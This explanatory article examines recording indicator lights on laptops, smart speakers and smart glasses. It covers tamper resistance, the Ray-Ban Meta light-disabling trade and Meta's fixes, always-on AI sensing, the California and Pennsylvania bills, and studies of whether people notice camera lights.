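TickTock failed on all three MacBooks tested, and it was unreliable on ten more that the team tried later with different equipment. The researchers suspect that the aluminium case and short cables weaken the signal. Playing sound through the speakers caused false signals on 20 of the 27 laptops, apparently because the speaker and microphone can share a clock. While sound was playing, TickTock correctly reported that the microphone was off only 26.2 percent of the time on average, but the figure was 83.4 percent for the six laptops released in 2019 or later. One older version of Linux kept the clock running even when the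 microphone was not recording, so TickTock wrongly reported that the microphone was on.

The method worked on only 21 of 40 other devices, including phones, tablets and smart speakers. Four of the eight smart speakers kept the clock running even when they weren't recording.

Like a properly wired light, TickTock doesn't depend on the laptop's software. The prototype was a stack of equipment on a table, and someone had to find the right frequency and position once for each laptop model. TickTock also can't tell whether a program saves or sends the sound. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test or of the meeting-app study on current products, so both should be read as evidence about products from 2022 and earlier.

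### An assistant that runs somewhere else

Pressing the mute button on an Echo stops Alexa from picking up speech through that speaker, but Alexa keeps running. Amazon processes spoken requests on its own servers. According to Amazon's *Turn Your Echo Device’s Microphones On or Off*, a muted Echo still takes commands through the phone app and the voice remote. The newer Alexa+ is also available on a website and across a user's compatible devices, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*.

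One button on Amazon's household robot, Astro, turns off its microphones, cameras and navigation sensors, and Amazon says the robot then can't move. Astro needs its sensors to move around, but an AI agent running on a distant server doesn't need a microphone to finish booking a trip, so turning one off wouldn't stop the booking.

A kill switch for an AI agent that runs on a remote server would have to cut different things depending on whether the user wants to stop it from observing her or from acting. To stop it from observing her, the switch would have to cut off every sensor and file store it can reach on all her devices. Cutting her home network would stop new data from leaving the house, but the server would keep what it had already received. To stop the agent from acting, someone would have to revoke its access to her accounts or shut down the program on the server.

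The user has no physical control over the server. Do and colleagues similarly limit their designs to data collection, because users typically can't reach the systems that transfer, store and process the data. The user can withdraw the agent's permission to use her bank account, but then she relies on the bank's software to refuse the agent. This is less reliable than cutting a wire, but safer than asking the agent to stop, because the agent doesn't control the bank.

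The company that runs the server can cut its power. But the same server may be working for many other customers, and the company could restart the task on another server without the user at home seeing any difference.

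## When the device's owner wants the light off

A wearer of smart glasses may want to film people without their noticing. The wearer can cover the light even if the maker has wired it to the camera's power line.

To protect bystanders, the glasses therefore have to turn the light on whenever the camera runs and also stop the camera whenever no light is getting out.

### Resistance, evidence and response

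Engineers use three terms for hardware that has to withstand people who can pick it up and open it:

- A **tamper-resistant** device is hard to alter, for example because it has a strong case or a hard coating over its chips.
- A **tamper-evident** device shows afterwards that someone has altered it, as a broken seal does.
- A **tamper-responding** device detects the alteration itself and reacts by shutting down or erasing its secrets.

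A device can have one of these properties without the others. A paper seal provides evidence but almost no resistance.

The US government's standard FIPS 140-3 sets requirements for all of them. It covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds secret keys and encrypts data, and NIST, the US standards agency, describes its four levels as increasing and "qualitative". According to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, the standard takes its detailed requirements from an international one, ISO/IEC 19790. An overview by the testing company atsec (2019) lists the physical requirements at each level:

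| Level | Main physical requirements | Protection against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Nothing beyond ordinary build quality |
| 2 | Opaque covering or enclosure, tamper evidence | Evidence |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating, protection from direct probing, detection and response for covers and doors | Resistance, and a response when someone opens the module |
| 4 | A detection and response "envelope", protection from deliberately induced faults | A response to entry from any side |

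At Level 3 and above, any tamper-evident seals must also carry unique identification (atsec, 2024), presumably so that nobody can replace a broken seal with an identical new one.

Devices usually respond to tampering by erasing their keys. DataLocker, which sells encrypted drives, reproduces the Level 3 wording from the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, which mentions circuitry that wipes unencrypted secrets when someone opens the cover. The stated aim is a "high probability" of detecting and responding to physical access, so even a standard written for government secrets did not promise certainty.

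FIPS 140-3 does not cover camera glasses, and its methods would only partly suit them. Its physical requirements protect what is inside an enclosure, but a bystander also has to be able to see the indicator from outside. An owner could cover the light on Level 4 hardware without breaching the enclosure. The response to tampering is also harder to design. A cryptographic module is of little use to a thief once it has erased its keys, but a camera needs no secret to take a picture, so the maker has to find another way to disable it.

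### Evidence that a bystander cannot see

Tamper evidence helps when someone inspects a device before relying on it. A security officer can check the seals on an encryption unit and take it out of service if one is broken. With smart glasses, only the wearer can make that check, and he already knows whether he has altered them.

Suppose a woman on a train notices a stranger's glasses from two metres away. She has a few seconds to look and can't reasonably ask to hold them. Even if he handed them over, she would need to know what an unaltered pair looks like up close to spot a change. She also has no reason to look more carefully, because an altered pair that is filming looks the same as an ordinary pair that is idle. 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* describes one altered pair that looked new and whose other functions all still worked.

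The evidence also comes too late for the woman on the train, since the wearer may already have the images. It may be useful to an employer who inspects glasses at the door, or to a court hearing a harassment case. A tamper response protects her by stopping the camera without anyone inspecting it. Tamper resistance helps her indirectly, by reducing the number of altered glasses she is likely to encounter.

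### The Ray-Ban Meta glasses

Meta's glasses have had a recording light since the first model went on sale in 2021, according to *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The white light blinks briefly for a photo and continuously during a video. Meta (2026) says the light has no off switch.

Starting with the second generation, Meta's glasses check whether the light is covered. If they detect that something is blocking it, they won't take photos or videos until it is clear. Tom's Guide's *This is the blink-and-you'll-miss-it sign that Meta glasses are recording* describes sensors that check for attempts to cover or disable the light. This was a form of tamper response, but it detected only some kinds of tampering. Meta says the first generation lacked it, and a bystander would have trouble telling the generations apart.

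In October 2025, 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was disabling the light on the glasses for a small fee and had customers around the United States. The glasses could detect that the light was covered, but not that it had been disabled.

The trade had grown by the following summer. Android Authority's *Modders are turning Ray-Ban Meta glasses into spy gear* (2026) reported in June that many people were charging $50 to $100 to destroy the light without triggering the camera lockout. Techwalla's *Ray-Ban Meta Recording Light Removal* found such services in at least 30 US states. It also cites tests by IPVM, a surveillance-equipment publication, which confirmed that the newest firmware still had the weakness. By Techwalla's count, Meta had publicly committed to stopping this more than 16 months earlier.

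Meta announced a broader response in July 2026. The glasses would disable the camera if they detected that someone had tampered with or destroyed the light, as well as when something covered it. The mandatory update went to second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses, Oakley Meta glasses and Meta's own-brand line. It also worked on glasses that people had already altered, so an owner who had paid for an alteration months earlier could lose the use of the camera.

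The July update still missed some coverings. Later that month, Engadget's *A $2 sticker let me bypass the Meta Glasses' anti-creep feature* tested several cheap ones and found them "surprisingly effective". They hid the light without damaging it, so the new check for damage did not stop them, and evidently neither did the older check for covering.

Another weakness was that the glasses checked the light only when a recording began, so the wearer could then hide it from bystanders for the rest of the video. Schenck (2026), in *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole*, reported on 27 August that Meta was sending out a fix. Checking a condition once and then assuming it still holds is a common software mistake. Repeated checks use power, and the camera can still capture a little between checks. Meta has not published how often its glasses check the light.

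By 23 September, TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'* had reported an independent test in which the updated glasses would not record if something covered the light at any point. Gizmodo had written in August that Meta had also curbed another method, removing the light, which had worked until recently. The September result is good evidence that Meta fixed the timing weakness, but a test can cover only the methods that the testers try. Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables business, told Capelouto (2026), in *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses*, that the contest had been "a little bit of a cat and mouse game" and that he doubted the company would ever be done countering new methods.

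### Six pairs tested in the Netherlands

Other makers of smart glasses seem to have the same difficulties as Meta. In September and October 2026, the Dutch data protection authority tested six pairs of AI camera glasses sold in the Netherlands. The anoni.net community's *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026) reports that five of the six kept recording after the testers covered the light. According to the manufacturers, this should not have been possible, the authority wrote in a press release carried in Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026).

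The authority did not name the brands, so nobody can tell from the results whether Meta's glasses were among the five. Six pairs are also a small sample. But the tests show that makers can build a working check, since one pair had one, and that a maker's promise is weak evidence that its glasses have one too. In August, before Samsung's AI glasses had gone on sale, the South Korean news agency Newsis reported Samsung's claim that covering or damaging the light immediately stops the camera. That claim needs the same kind of testing.

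The Dutch testers also found a flaw in several of the glasses that let someone nearby connect without the user's login details and take photos or videos. The wearer is then a victim too, and the light might be his only warning.

### Why no check can be final

Meta has had to keep revising its protection partly because of mistakes, such as checking the light only once. There is also a more general reason, which would apply to a maker who made no mistakes:

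1. A device can refuse to record without a visible light only if it can sense its own light.
2. Whatever does the sensing is itself a component, and the owner can reach it.
3. An owner with enough skill and time can therefore alter that component or cause it to give a false reading.
4. So a check of this kind can make secret recording more expensive and less attractive, but not impossible.

The first step explains much of what happened to Meta. The original check did not detect damage, and the July version missed some coverings and did not detect changes made after recording had begun. In each case the glasses worked as Meta had programmed them to, but they could not detect the tampering.

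Sealing the sensing component inside a tamper-responding enclosure, like those at the higher levels of FIPS 140-3, would help against anyone who opens the glasses, but it wouldn't avoid the second step. The sensor has to detect what is happening in front of the light, so some part of it must face outwards, where the owner can reach it. Adding another sensor to monitor the first doesn't solve this, because the owner can reach that one too.

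Designers have the most room at the third step. An owner who can reach a component may still be unable to defeat it, and defeating it could require anything from no skill to that of a well-equipped laboratory. The argument rules out a perfect check, but it doesn't limit how expensive a good one can make the attack, and the difference between a few dollars and several thousand would matter a great deal to bystanders.

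Stricter checks also inconvenience honest owners. Dirt or hair might block the light, or a fall might break it, and the glasses can't detect why no light is getting out. Meta's glasses prompt the wearer to clear a covered light, which is a minor nuisance. A broken light is worse because, according to Engadget, physical damage locks the camera permanently. Makers therefore have some reason to tolerate doubtful readings, but doing so makes it a little easier for people to hide the light on purpose.

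A check also doesn't protect anyone from the manufacturer, which still decides when the light comes on. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Financial Times report that Meta executives discussed leaving the light off for some AI features of a prototype.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

The main reply to this argument is that most misuse is probably casual. Someone who films strangers for a social media joke may do it if he can cover the light with tape, but not if he has to find a stranger with tools, pay him and hand over his glasses. If most would-be secret filmers are like this, even a modest obstacle protects many people.

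Meta's July update raised the expected cost of disabling the light by putting the camera itself at risk, which a better lock would not have done. Suppose someone values the camera in his glasses at $150 and pays $60 to have the light disabled. Before the update, the $60 was his whole cost. If he now expects a one in two chance that Meta will detect the alteration and disable the camera, his expected cost is $60 plus half of $150, or $135. Even if nobody can detect the alteration on the day he pays for it, a later update might, and that possibility adds to his expected cost.

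Meta's figures fit the view that few owners go to this trouble. On 1 September 2026, Capelouto reported that Meta had disabled the cameras on thousands of pairs and that it estimated people had tampered with less than 0.1 percent of all glasses sold. That could still mean several thousand altered pairs, since 7 million pairs were sold in 2025 alone.

The estimate has several weaknesses as evidence for deterrence. It comes from Meta, which has an interest in a low number. It presumably leaves out alterations that the glasses failed to detect, and it may also leave out people who only covered the light. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show how many people would have altered their glasses without the obstacles, since most owners may not want to film in secret.

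The average alteration rate can also mislead a bystander. If fewer than one pair of glasses in a thousand is altered, an unlit light on a randomly chosen wearer's pair is good evidence that he isn't filming. But wearers who want to film secretly are much more likely than others to pay for an alteration, so the rate among all owners is a poor guide to the risk a woman faces from a man who has followed her across a park.

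The strongest reason to doubt deterrence is that a person who wants to film can pay someone else to disable the light. Once one person has worked out how to do it, he can do it for hundreds of customers, so the security of the glasses depends on the abilities of the most skilled person willing to sell the service. For everyone else, the obstacle is mostly the price, which at $50 to $100 was low compared with the cost of the glasses. Cheap coverings weaken deterrence further, because a factory can mass-produce them and the buyer needs neither skill nor an appointment.

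Scale also works in Meta's favour, though, because Meta can send one update to millions of pairs, while someone who alters glasses by hand has to work on each pair separately. The July update undid alterations that people had spent months selling. So the services weaken the case for deterrence without refuting it, and much depends on how quickly the maker responds. By Techwalla's count, Meta took well over a year to act on its commitment, and during that time a buyer could be fairly confident that his alteration would last. The timing fix came faster, and a buyer who expects that speed has less reason to pay for an alteration.

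Capelouto reports that Meta is running advertisements to teach the public how to tell when someone is recording. As more people learn to rely on the light, it works better on unaltered glasses, but an altered pair also becomes more useful to someone who wants to deceive them.

### Listings, bans and the law

Meta also says it removes advertisements, posts and Marketplace listings for tampering services, may ban the accounts behind them, and takes legal action against sellers, including those who operate outside its platforms. These measures address the weakness in the deterrence argument, since closing one busy service affects many potential customers. They don't stop people from altering their own glasses, and a seller who loses a listing on Facebook can advertise elsewhere. Mark McCreary, a lawyer at the firm Fox Rothschild, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the July safeguard was a positive move,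 but wondered whether Meta was trying to distract attention from its prototype.

Legislators have also proposed penalties. According to PPC Land, a US state bill from February 2026, Senate Bill 1130, would make it a crime to disable the indicator light on a wearable recording device used inside a place of business, or to sell technology that can do so. Repeat offenders could face fines of up to $10,000. A proposed Pennsylvania law would require a visible light on such devices and forbid users to disable it. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s face-recognition code raises new concerns about smart glasses* (2026) argues in response to the Pennsylvania proposal that a light helps only if it is both mandatory and hard to bypass. Fines, like the risk of losing the camera, give owners a reason not to alter the light, but a fine can be imposed only if someone discovers the alteration, and bystanders are badly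 placed to do that.

German law puts more of the burden on the maker. It bans devices whose design makes them especially suited to covert recording, but the federal agency that oversees the market considers glasses with an indicator light to be outside the ban. That reading gives makers a legal reason to fit a light but much less reason to make it hard to defeat. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, has asked for the ban to cover any device technically capable of recording unnoticed, with an exception for people who use one because of a disability. Glasses that keep filming with the light covered would clearly risk being banned under that test. If lawmakers took the wording literally, the ban might cover every pair, since no check can rule out secret recording completely.

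The Dutch authority wants makers to ensure that nobody can easily hide the light while the glasses keep recording. It also advises building owners and managers to prohibit the glasses in their house rules, and Capelouto reports that several workplaces have already done so. Such a rule doesn't depend on the light, but to enforce it someone has to recognize the glasses, which can look much like an ordinary pair. A free app called Nearby Glasses tries to detect them by looking for Bluetooth signals from known manufacturers. It can mistake a virtual-reality headset for glasses, and it can't show whether anyone is recording.

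## Whether an AI that looks without saving is recording

A recording light can mislead people even when nobody has tampered with it. If the maker decides that some uses of the camera don't count as recording, the light can stay dark during those uses by design. This matters more now that smart glasses use their cameras to answer the wearer's questions as well as to take pictures.

### Four things a device can do with what it sees

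A camcorder mostly did one thing with what it saw, which was to put it on tape. A device with an AI assistant can treat an image or a sound in several ways, and it can do some of them without the others:

- The sensor has power and produces data.
- A program analyses the data, for instance to read a sign or recognize a word.
- The device sends the data, or the result of the analysis, to another machine.
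- Someone keeps the data or the result.

| Event | Indicators that respond to it |
|---|---|
| The sensor has power | A light on the sensor's power line. On-screen marks come close, since they show that an app has access to the sensor. The Echo's red light shows the reverse, that the microphones have no power |
| A program analyses the data | No common camera or microphone indicator responds to analysis as such |
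| The device sends data | The light on Meta's glasses, but only while the wearer streams video |
| Someone keeps the data | The light on Meta's glasses, but only for photos and videos that go to the wearer's gallery |

A light on the camera's power line is the most cautious choice, because nobody can analyse, send or keep new images from a camera that is off. However, it also comes on for harmless uses. A light that responds only to saved images gives fewer warnings, but while it is dark a program may still be analysing what the camera sees and sending the results elsewhere. The maker considers this correct behaviour, but the light has failed to warn anyone who thinks a dark light means the camera is off.

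A light that indicates when images are saved also requires users to trust more of the system. Wiring alone cannot detect whether an image is meant for a photo album or a translation program, so software has to make that distinction and control the light.

### Meta's gallery rule

Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), a short policy paper, divides uses of the glasses' camera into two groups. In "active capture", the wearer takes photos or videos to keep or share, and the light comes on. With "AI features", Meta's assistant uses images from the camera to answer a question about the surroundings, and the light can stay off.

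Meta gives two reasons for not blinking the light during every AI request. People photographed in a restaurant may want to know about it because the picture may be shared, whereas someone who asks the glasses to translate a menu wants help, not a picture. Meta also worries that people would stop noticing the light if it blinked for every request. In place of the light, the company promises safeguards such as "removing key identifiable information". The paper does not explain how Meta does this, or whether it happens before the image leaves the glasses.

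Meta follows the same rule in the questions and answers it published in July 2026, promising a blinking light when the glasses capture content "for your gallery". Its product page is less precise, saying that the light comes on when buyers record or take photos. A buyer could reasonably expect that to include AI requests, because Meta also says users can "take an image" and ask the assistant about it.

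Meta's light also comes on during live streaming, even if nobody saves the stream. It seems meant to warn bystanders when other people may see the images, not only when the images are saved. That is a sensible purpose, but people may sometimes see images sent to AI features too. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that contractors may sometimes review media that users share with Meta AI, after filtering meant to remove identifying information.

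The Ray-Ban Meta glasses launched in 2023 are an exception. According to a footnote in Meta's paper, their light comes on for every use of the camera "due to the device architecture". Meta doesn't elaborate, but presumably the light in that model is tied more closely to the camera, so software can't treat the two kinds of use differently. If so, an unlit light is stronger evidence that the camera isn't in use on the older glasses than on newer ones.

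### Glasses that look all day

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing glasses with a feature it calls "super sensing". According to UploadVR's *Meta Still Internally Debating Privacy Of Always-On AI Glasses*, the camera would take a picture every few seconds while the microphones collected sound continuously. An AI model would analyse both and upload its analysis as text to Meta's servers. The wearer could later ask what someone had said or where their keys were. At one picture every five seconds, sixteen hours of wear would produce 11,520 pictures.

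MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026) reports that, in one proposed version, Meta would neither store the raw images and sound nor give the user access to them. The company was also discussing whether to train its AI models on data from the glasses.

Meta's executives did not want the light on during super sensing, although UploadVR notes that the company had made no final decision. The report also suggested that Meta could bring the feature to existing glasses through a software update. Such an update could change what it means when the light is off, without any visible change to the glasses.

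Meta spokesperson Dina El-Kassaby said the company does not comment on internal prototypes but builds privacy in "from the ground up". She pointed to Meta's Aria research glasses, which she said help people "without capturing photos and videos the way traditional cameras work". She told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the glasses "need to be loved" by the people around the wearer as well as by the wearer, but did not say whether the light would be on.

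### The argument for leaving the light off

UploadVR gives the reasoning behind the plan in brief: the user could not get at the images and sound, and the system would not store them after processing. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The device stores nothing for the user.
2. If it stores nothing for the user, it is not recording.
3. If it is not recording, it needs no light.

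Suppose a traveller asks her AI glasses to translate a menu. No photo appears in her gallery, but the company may still have kept data from the request. Dark Reading's *Meta's AI-Powered Ray-Bans Portend Privacy Issues* quotes an earlier Meta FAQ saying that the company stored all photos it processed with AI and used them to improve its products. That policy may have changed since. For voice requests, Meta's *AI GLASSES LEGAL* page states that the company stores audio recordings and transcripts by default, and Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* reports that users in the United States can no longer opt out.

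A diner at the next table could therefore end up in a stored picture that the traveller can't open. "Nothing is stored for the user" is a much weaker claim than "nothing is stored". But the argument would work for the menu if Meta deleted the image at once, because few people would call this recording and it is hard to see what the diner would gain from a warning.

The third premise is false for faces, because the harm comes from the analysis. If the glasses compare a stranger's face with a database, show the wearer her name and then delete both the picture and the name, nobody has kept a record, but the wearer knows who the stranger is and can look up where she lives. Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* reports that two Harvard students demonstrated this kind of identification in 2024, using images streamed from Ray-Ban Meta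 glasses and an outside face-search service. Meta replied that the same software could work with almost any camera. That is true, but people are more likely to notice a phone pointed at them. Meta has not released its own face recognition for the glasses, but the companion app contained dormant code for it, which Meta removed after the code became public.

The case for leaving the indicator light off is strongest for a smart speaker waiting for its wake word. A small program on the speaker typically compares the last few moments of sound with the pattern of the wake word and then overwrites them. Meta's glasses also listen for "Hey Meta" by default, according to Android Central's *Ray-Ban Meta tips and tricks*. The program analyzes sound continuously, but nothing leaves the device unless it detects the word, correctly or not.

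Most owners seem to accept this, partly because the sound isn't stored and partly because the analysis detects only whether somebody has just said the wake word, and only the device uses that result. If the program also worked out who was in the room and whether they were arguing, and told the owner, the other people in the room would have good reason to want a light, even if the program still overwrote all the sound.

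For super sensing, the argument fails at its first premise, because a system that can tell the wearer what someone said at breakfast must have stored something about breakfast. A text transcript is still a record, like a court stenographer's. Louisiana's legislature seems to have taken a similar view. *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) reports that a law the state enacted this year requires wearers of smart glasses to notify the people they are talking to when they are recording or transcribing, with some exceptions.

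Whether an AI saves data is a poor test of whether bystanders need a warning. A better test would depend on what the analysis produces and who receives it, but that would be much harder to build into an indicator light.

### Sensing as something separate from recording

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, argues for distinguishing sensing from recording in its November 2026 guide, *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses*. One chapter heading says that sensing is not automatically recording. The guide argues that how openly a device captures data, and for what purpose, matters as well as whether it captures any.

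Bitkom's best evidence is that many machines have to sense their surroundings constantly. Robot vacuum cleaners map rooms with cameras or lasers, cars detect pedestrians, and some headphones analyse the noise around them. Household robots will need to recognize the people they work beside. If the law treated all of this as recording, a vacuum cleaner would have to signal that it was recording whenever it ran. People would learn very little from that signal and might come to ignore it on a device that was filming them.

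Engineers and lawyers can reasonably distinguish between looking and recording because they can examine what a device does with its data, but the person in front of the device can't. Biometric Update raises this objection to Meta's glasses, saying that someone looking at the wearer may not know whether the device is processing information without saving a photo or video. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026), an analysis of a bill on wearable cameras, includes an example that the campaign group Consumer Reports gave legislators. A woman realized during an intimate waxing appointment that the technician was wearing Meta glasses. The technician assured her that the glasses weren't recording, but she had no way to verify it.

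Even if the technician was telling the truth and the light was dark, the assistant could still have been using the camera under Meta's rule. The woman would have had to trust the technician about the recording and Meta about any other use of the camera.

In a representative Bitkom survey of Germans aged 16 and over, 82 percent considered it important that devices clearly mark a recording in progress, and 76 percent did not want others to record them with smart glasses. The published figures refer to recording, so they don't settle whether people also want a signal when a camera analyzes a scene without recording it. Many respondents may never have considered that possibility.

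### A light that never goes off

Meta worries that people will stop noticing a light that is often on. This is plausible, although its paper cites no experiment. The problem gets worse the longer the light is on. If a wearer asks ten questions a day and each uses the camera for five seconds, a light that covered AI requests would be on for an extra 50 seconds a day, which would hardly train anyone to ignore it. With super sensing, the light would be on from morning to night, and a colleague could no longer use it to tell when the wearer started filming. The argument against a light is therefore strongest for super sensing, the feature that collects the most.

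The glasses look like ordinary Ray-Bans, so even if the light were on all day, a stranger who saw it would at least learn that they had a camera and that it was in use. If she asked the wearer to turn the feature off, she could see whether he had.

A maker could also use two signals, for example a steady light while the AI is sensing and a blinking one while the glasses save or stream video. Apple already uses different colours for the camera and the microphone. A second signal would be harder to explain to the public, and many bystanders may not understand the first. Another option is to mark the camera permanently, so that the light only has to show what changes. Knake (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI Modes Record Without the LED* that HateAid, a German group in a legal dispute with Meta over the glasses, has called for colour-coded markings of this kind.

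### California's Senate Bill 1130

A law that requires an indicator light must specify when the light comes on and which devices need one. California's legislature tried to do both in Senate Bill 1130, the bill against disabling recording lights. At the request of the Assembly's privacy committee, the bill's author, Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, added a requirement that manufacturers and sellers provide an indicator.

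PPC Land's *California bill targets secret recordings by smart glasses in workplaces* (2026) quotes the bill's February text, which defined a device as anything that "can be worn on or attached to the body" and can record sound or video or transmit the data it receives. By late June the device had to be "designed to be worn", which presumably excluded most phones, but the definition still included devices that transmit data without recording it.

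A definition based on storage would miss glasses that kept nothing themselves and sent everything to a server, so there is good reason to include transmission. But the wider wording also covered the wireless headsets restaurant staff use to talk to each other, as a business coalition led by the trade association TechNet complained. Hearing aids, which process nearby voices without storing anything, needed an exemption.

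The bill was less clear about when the indicator must come on. The June version required that people nearby be able to tell that the device "is recording". The final version of 4 September, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 1130* (2026), required an indicator prominent enough to alert a reasonable person to the "capturing activity", starting in 2028. Under the June wording, Meta could have argued that super sensing is not recording. The word "capturing" makes that argument harder, since the glasses would be taking pictures and collecting sound. But the committee's analysis of the June version lists no definition of either word, and Meta already reserves "active capture" for what the wearer saves or streams. The bill also referred to capturing "sound or video", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a single still photo of a menu.

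Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (Austin, 2026) reports that he considered the definition of a wearable recording device too broad and noted that state law already bars recording people without consent in private spaces. Sataua reports that he objected in particular to including some smartwatches, which he thought could cause "significant confusion and unintended consequences". He accepted that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response", but his office would not say whether he would support a narrower bill. CalMatters lists the veto as awaiting consideration in the state Senate, so the bill is not law.

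Newsom's objection was about which devices the bill covered. Limiting the bill to wearable cameras would have addressed much of that objection but would have left out audio-only devices. Legislators would still have had to decide whether a camera that processes images without saving them must show a light.

### Pennsylvania's House Bill 2603

Pennsylvania's bill has much the same structure. BGR's *New Law Would Require A Recording Light On All Smart Glasses* reports that the bill is aimed mainly at smart glasses but covers any wearable device that can record or transmit data. The light would have to show that the device is "capturing sound or video" (bill text quoted in Littlechild, 2026, *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light*). Wearers would also need specific permission to record anyone else, with very limited exceptions, and shops would have to give buyers a separate document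 explaining the rules.

LegiScan's *PA HB2603* (2026) shows that the bill went on 5 June to the House Communications and Technology Committee, which its sponsor, Joe Ciresi, chairs. Sataua reports that a Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill on recording lights in October. The report doesn't give the bill's number, but it was probably House Bill 2603. The legislative session was ending by then. Bills that had not passed would have to start again the following year, according to The Express' *As Pennsylvania’s legislature wraps up its session, many bipartisan bills are poised* (2026). There is no sign that House Bill 2603 became law.

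The bill that advanced in October would also forbid devices from using biometric data, such as the shape of a face, to identify anyone other than the user. This rule does not depend on a light, and it would apply even if the glasses deleted the picture a moment later, so a maker could not avoid it by arguing that nothing had been recorded. It would also protect a stranger better than a light could, because the wearer might already have her name by the time she noticed the light.

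## Whether people notice and understand the light

A light protects only people who see it, know what it means and can do something about it. Even a light that nobody can disable fails if any of these steps fails. Losses at each step multiply, so if half the people near a camera see its light, half of those understand it and half of those can act on it, the light helps one person in eight. A rule against identifying strangers, by contrast, can protect even people who never look at the glasses.

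### Noticing a light beside the screen

In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015) measured how many laptop users notice a camera light come on. They brought 98 people into a university laboratory and told them the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each participant sat at a laptop with a blue light next to the camera lens and spent 10 to 15 minutes reading a text, writing an essay, playing a number game or watching a lecture. At some point after the first five minutes, the camera recorded for ten seconds with its light on. Each participant then did a short printed test at the same desk, and the camera recorded for another ten seconds.

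Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether anything unexpected had happened, without mentioning the camera. They then showed them a list of events, most of which had not happened, and asked them to select the ones that had.

| Activity | People | Mentioned the light or camera unprompted | Selected the light from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 28 | 46% | 54% |
| Essay | 28 | 25% | 36% |
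| Game | 20 | 25% | 45% |
| Video | 22 | 9% | 45% |
| All computer tasks | 98 | 28% | 45% |
| Printed test | 98 | 0% | 5% |

The differences between the four computer tasks were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with groups this small. The drop between the computer tasks and the printed test was much larger, from 44 people to 5 on the more generous measure.

People can misremember, or select an event because it sounds plausible, so the researchers also watched the recordings of the 94 participants who allowed it. They judged that 49 percent looked at the camera during the computer task and 4 percent during the printed test, close to the figures from the list. Of the 46 who looked during the computer task, 33 did so immediately and the rest within four seconds. So people seem to notice the light when it comes on but seldom look again while it stays on, at least over ten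 seconds.

The 5 percent figure probably matters more for privacy. The people doing the printed test were still sitting directly in front of the laptop, and someone getting dressed across the room would presumably be no more likely to notice the light. In an online survey of 492 webcam owners, Portnoff and colleagues found that 41 percent were comfortable changing clothes in front of an open laptop. They also point out that an intruder can wait until nobody is using the computer.

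The experiment has some weaknesses. A real intruder might record for hours instead of ten seconds, giving the victim more chances to glance at the light. Participants were using someone else's laptop and may have paid less attention to its lights than to those on their own. Everyone did the computer task first, so the first recording could have affected how they reacted to the second, although the researchers found no sign of this for the ordinary light. The percentages could easily be different in a bedroom, but these problems are unlikely to explain the whole drop from 45 percent to 5.

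### A bigger signal that people understood no better

In a second experiment, with 81 new participants, the researchers tried a much more obvious signal. When the camera came on, a translucent red picture of a camera filled the screen and blinked for three seconds, then shrank into the corner and blinked for another seven. A control group had only the blue light. Everyone watched the lecture and then did the printed test.

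| Selected from the list | Light only (37 people) | Light and red camera picture (44 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Video task: the signal appeared | 41% | 93% |
| Video task: the camera recorded | 38% | 25% |
| Printed test: the signal appeared | 5% | 59% |
| Printed test: the camera recorded | 5% | 18% |

The picture more than doubled the share of people who noticed a signal at the computer, and raised it about elevenfold during the printed test. But it did not significantly change how many people realized that the camera had recorded them. Most people who saw the picture of a camera did not understand it, and several remembered only red arrows, shapes or symbols.

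Some people may also have misunderstood the plain light. In the first experiment, 20 of the 44 people who selected the light during the computer task did not select that the camera had recorded. The researchers treat this only as a possible sign of confusion, because some participants may have missed the instruction that they could choose more than one answer. Taken at face value, the answers show that 24 of the 98 participants both saw the light and knew the camera was recording. Another nine selected the recording but not the light.

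The second experiment doesn't show which feature of the picture made it noticeable, because the picture differed from the light in size, colour and movement. In a small pilot, the researchers also made the ordinary light blink. This did not perform significantly better, but the hardware allowed only one blink every two seconds, and faster blinking might.

A big signal also has to be hard to fake or remove. The researchers drew the red picture with ordinary software, so an intruder with root access could have disabled it, and they say a real version would need to be built in hardware. Another option might be isolated code, since the exclave code that draws Apple's small dot could presumably draw something larger. With either approach, every video call would start with a large red picture, which many people would dislike and might learn to ignore.

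Portnoff and colleagues suggest some other changes that nobody in their experiments tested:

- A sound could reach someone who is not looking at the screen, but not someone who has muted the computer or cannot hear it.
- A light in the shape of a video camera might be easier to understand than a plain dot.
- A message could explain the signal the first time someone uses the camera, although people might close it unread or mistake it for malicious software.

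### Seeing the light and explaining it away

Nineteen people in the online survey said their camera light had come on when they were not using the camera. Eighteen thought this was normal or a mistake. The other person's computer had ransomware, malicious software that demands money, which had turned on the camera to frighten them. They covered the lens with black tape.

Most of the eighteen may well have been right that the light was harmless, since a program can turn on the camera for an innocent reason. But they had no way to tell a harmless light from a dangerous one, and people usually think of the harmless explanation first.

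In Lower Merion, Pennsylvania, the lights on students' MacBooks flashed each time school officials used them to take a picture. According to news reports from the time, some students saw the light flicker, and the school district blamed a technical glitch. The district settled with the victims in 2010, after the press had reported the spying.

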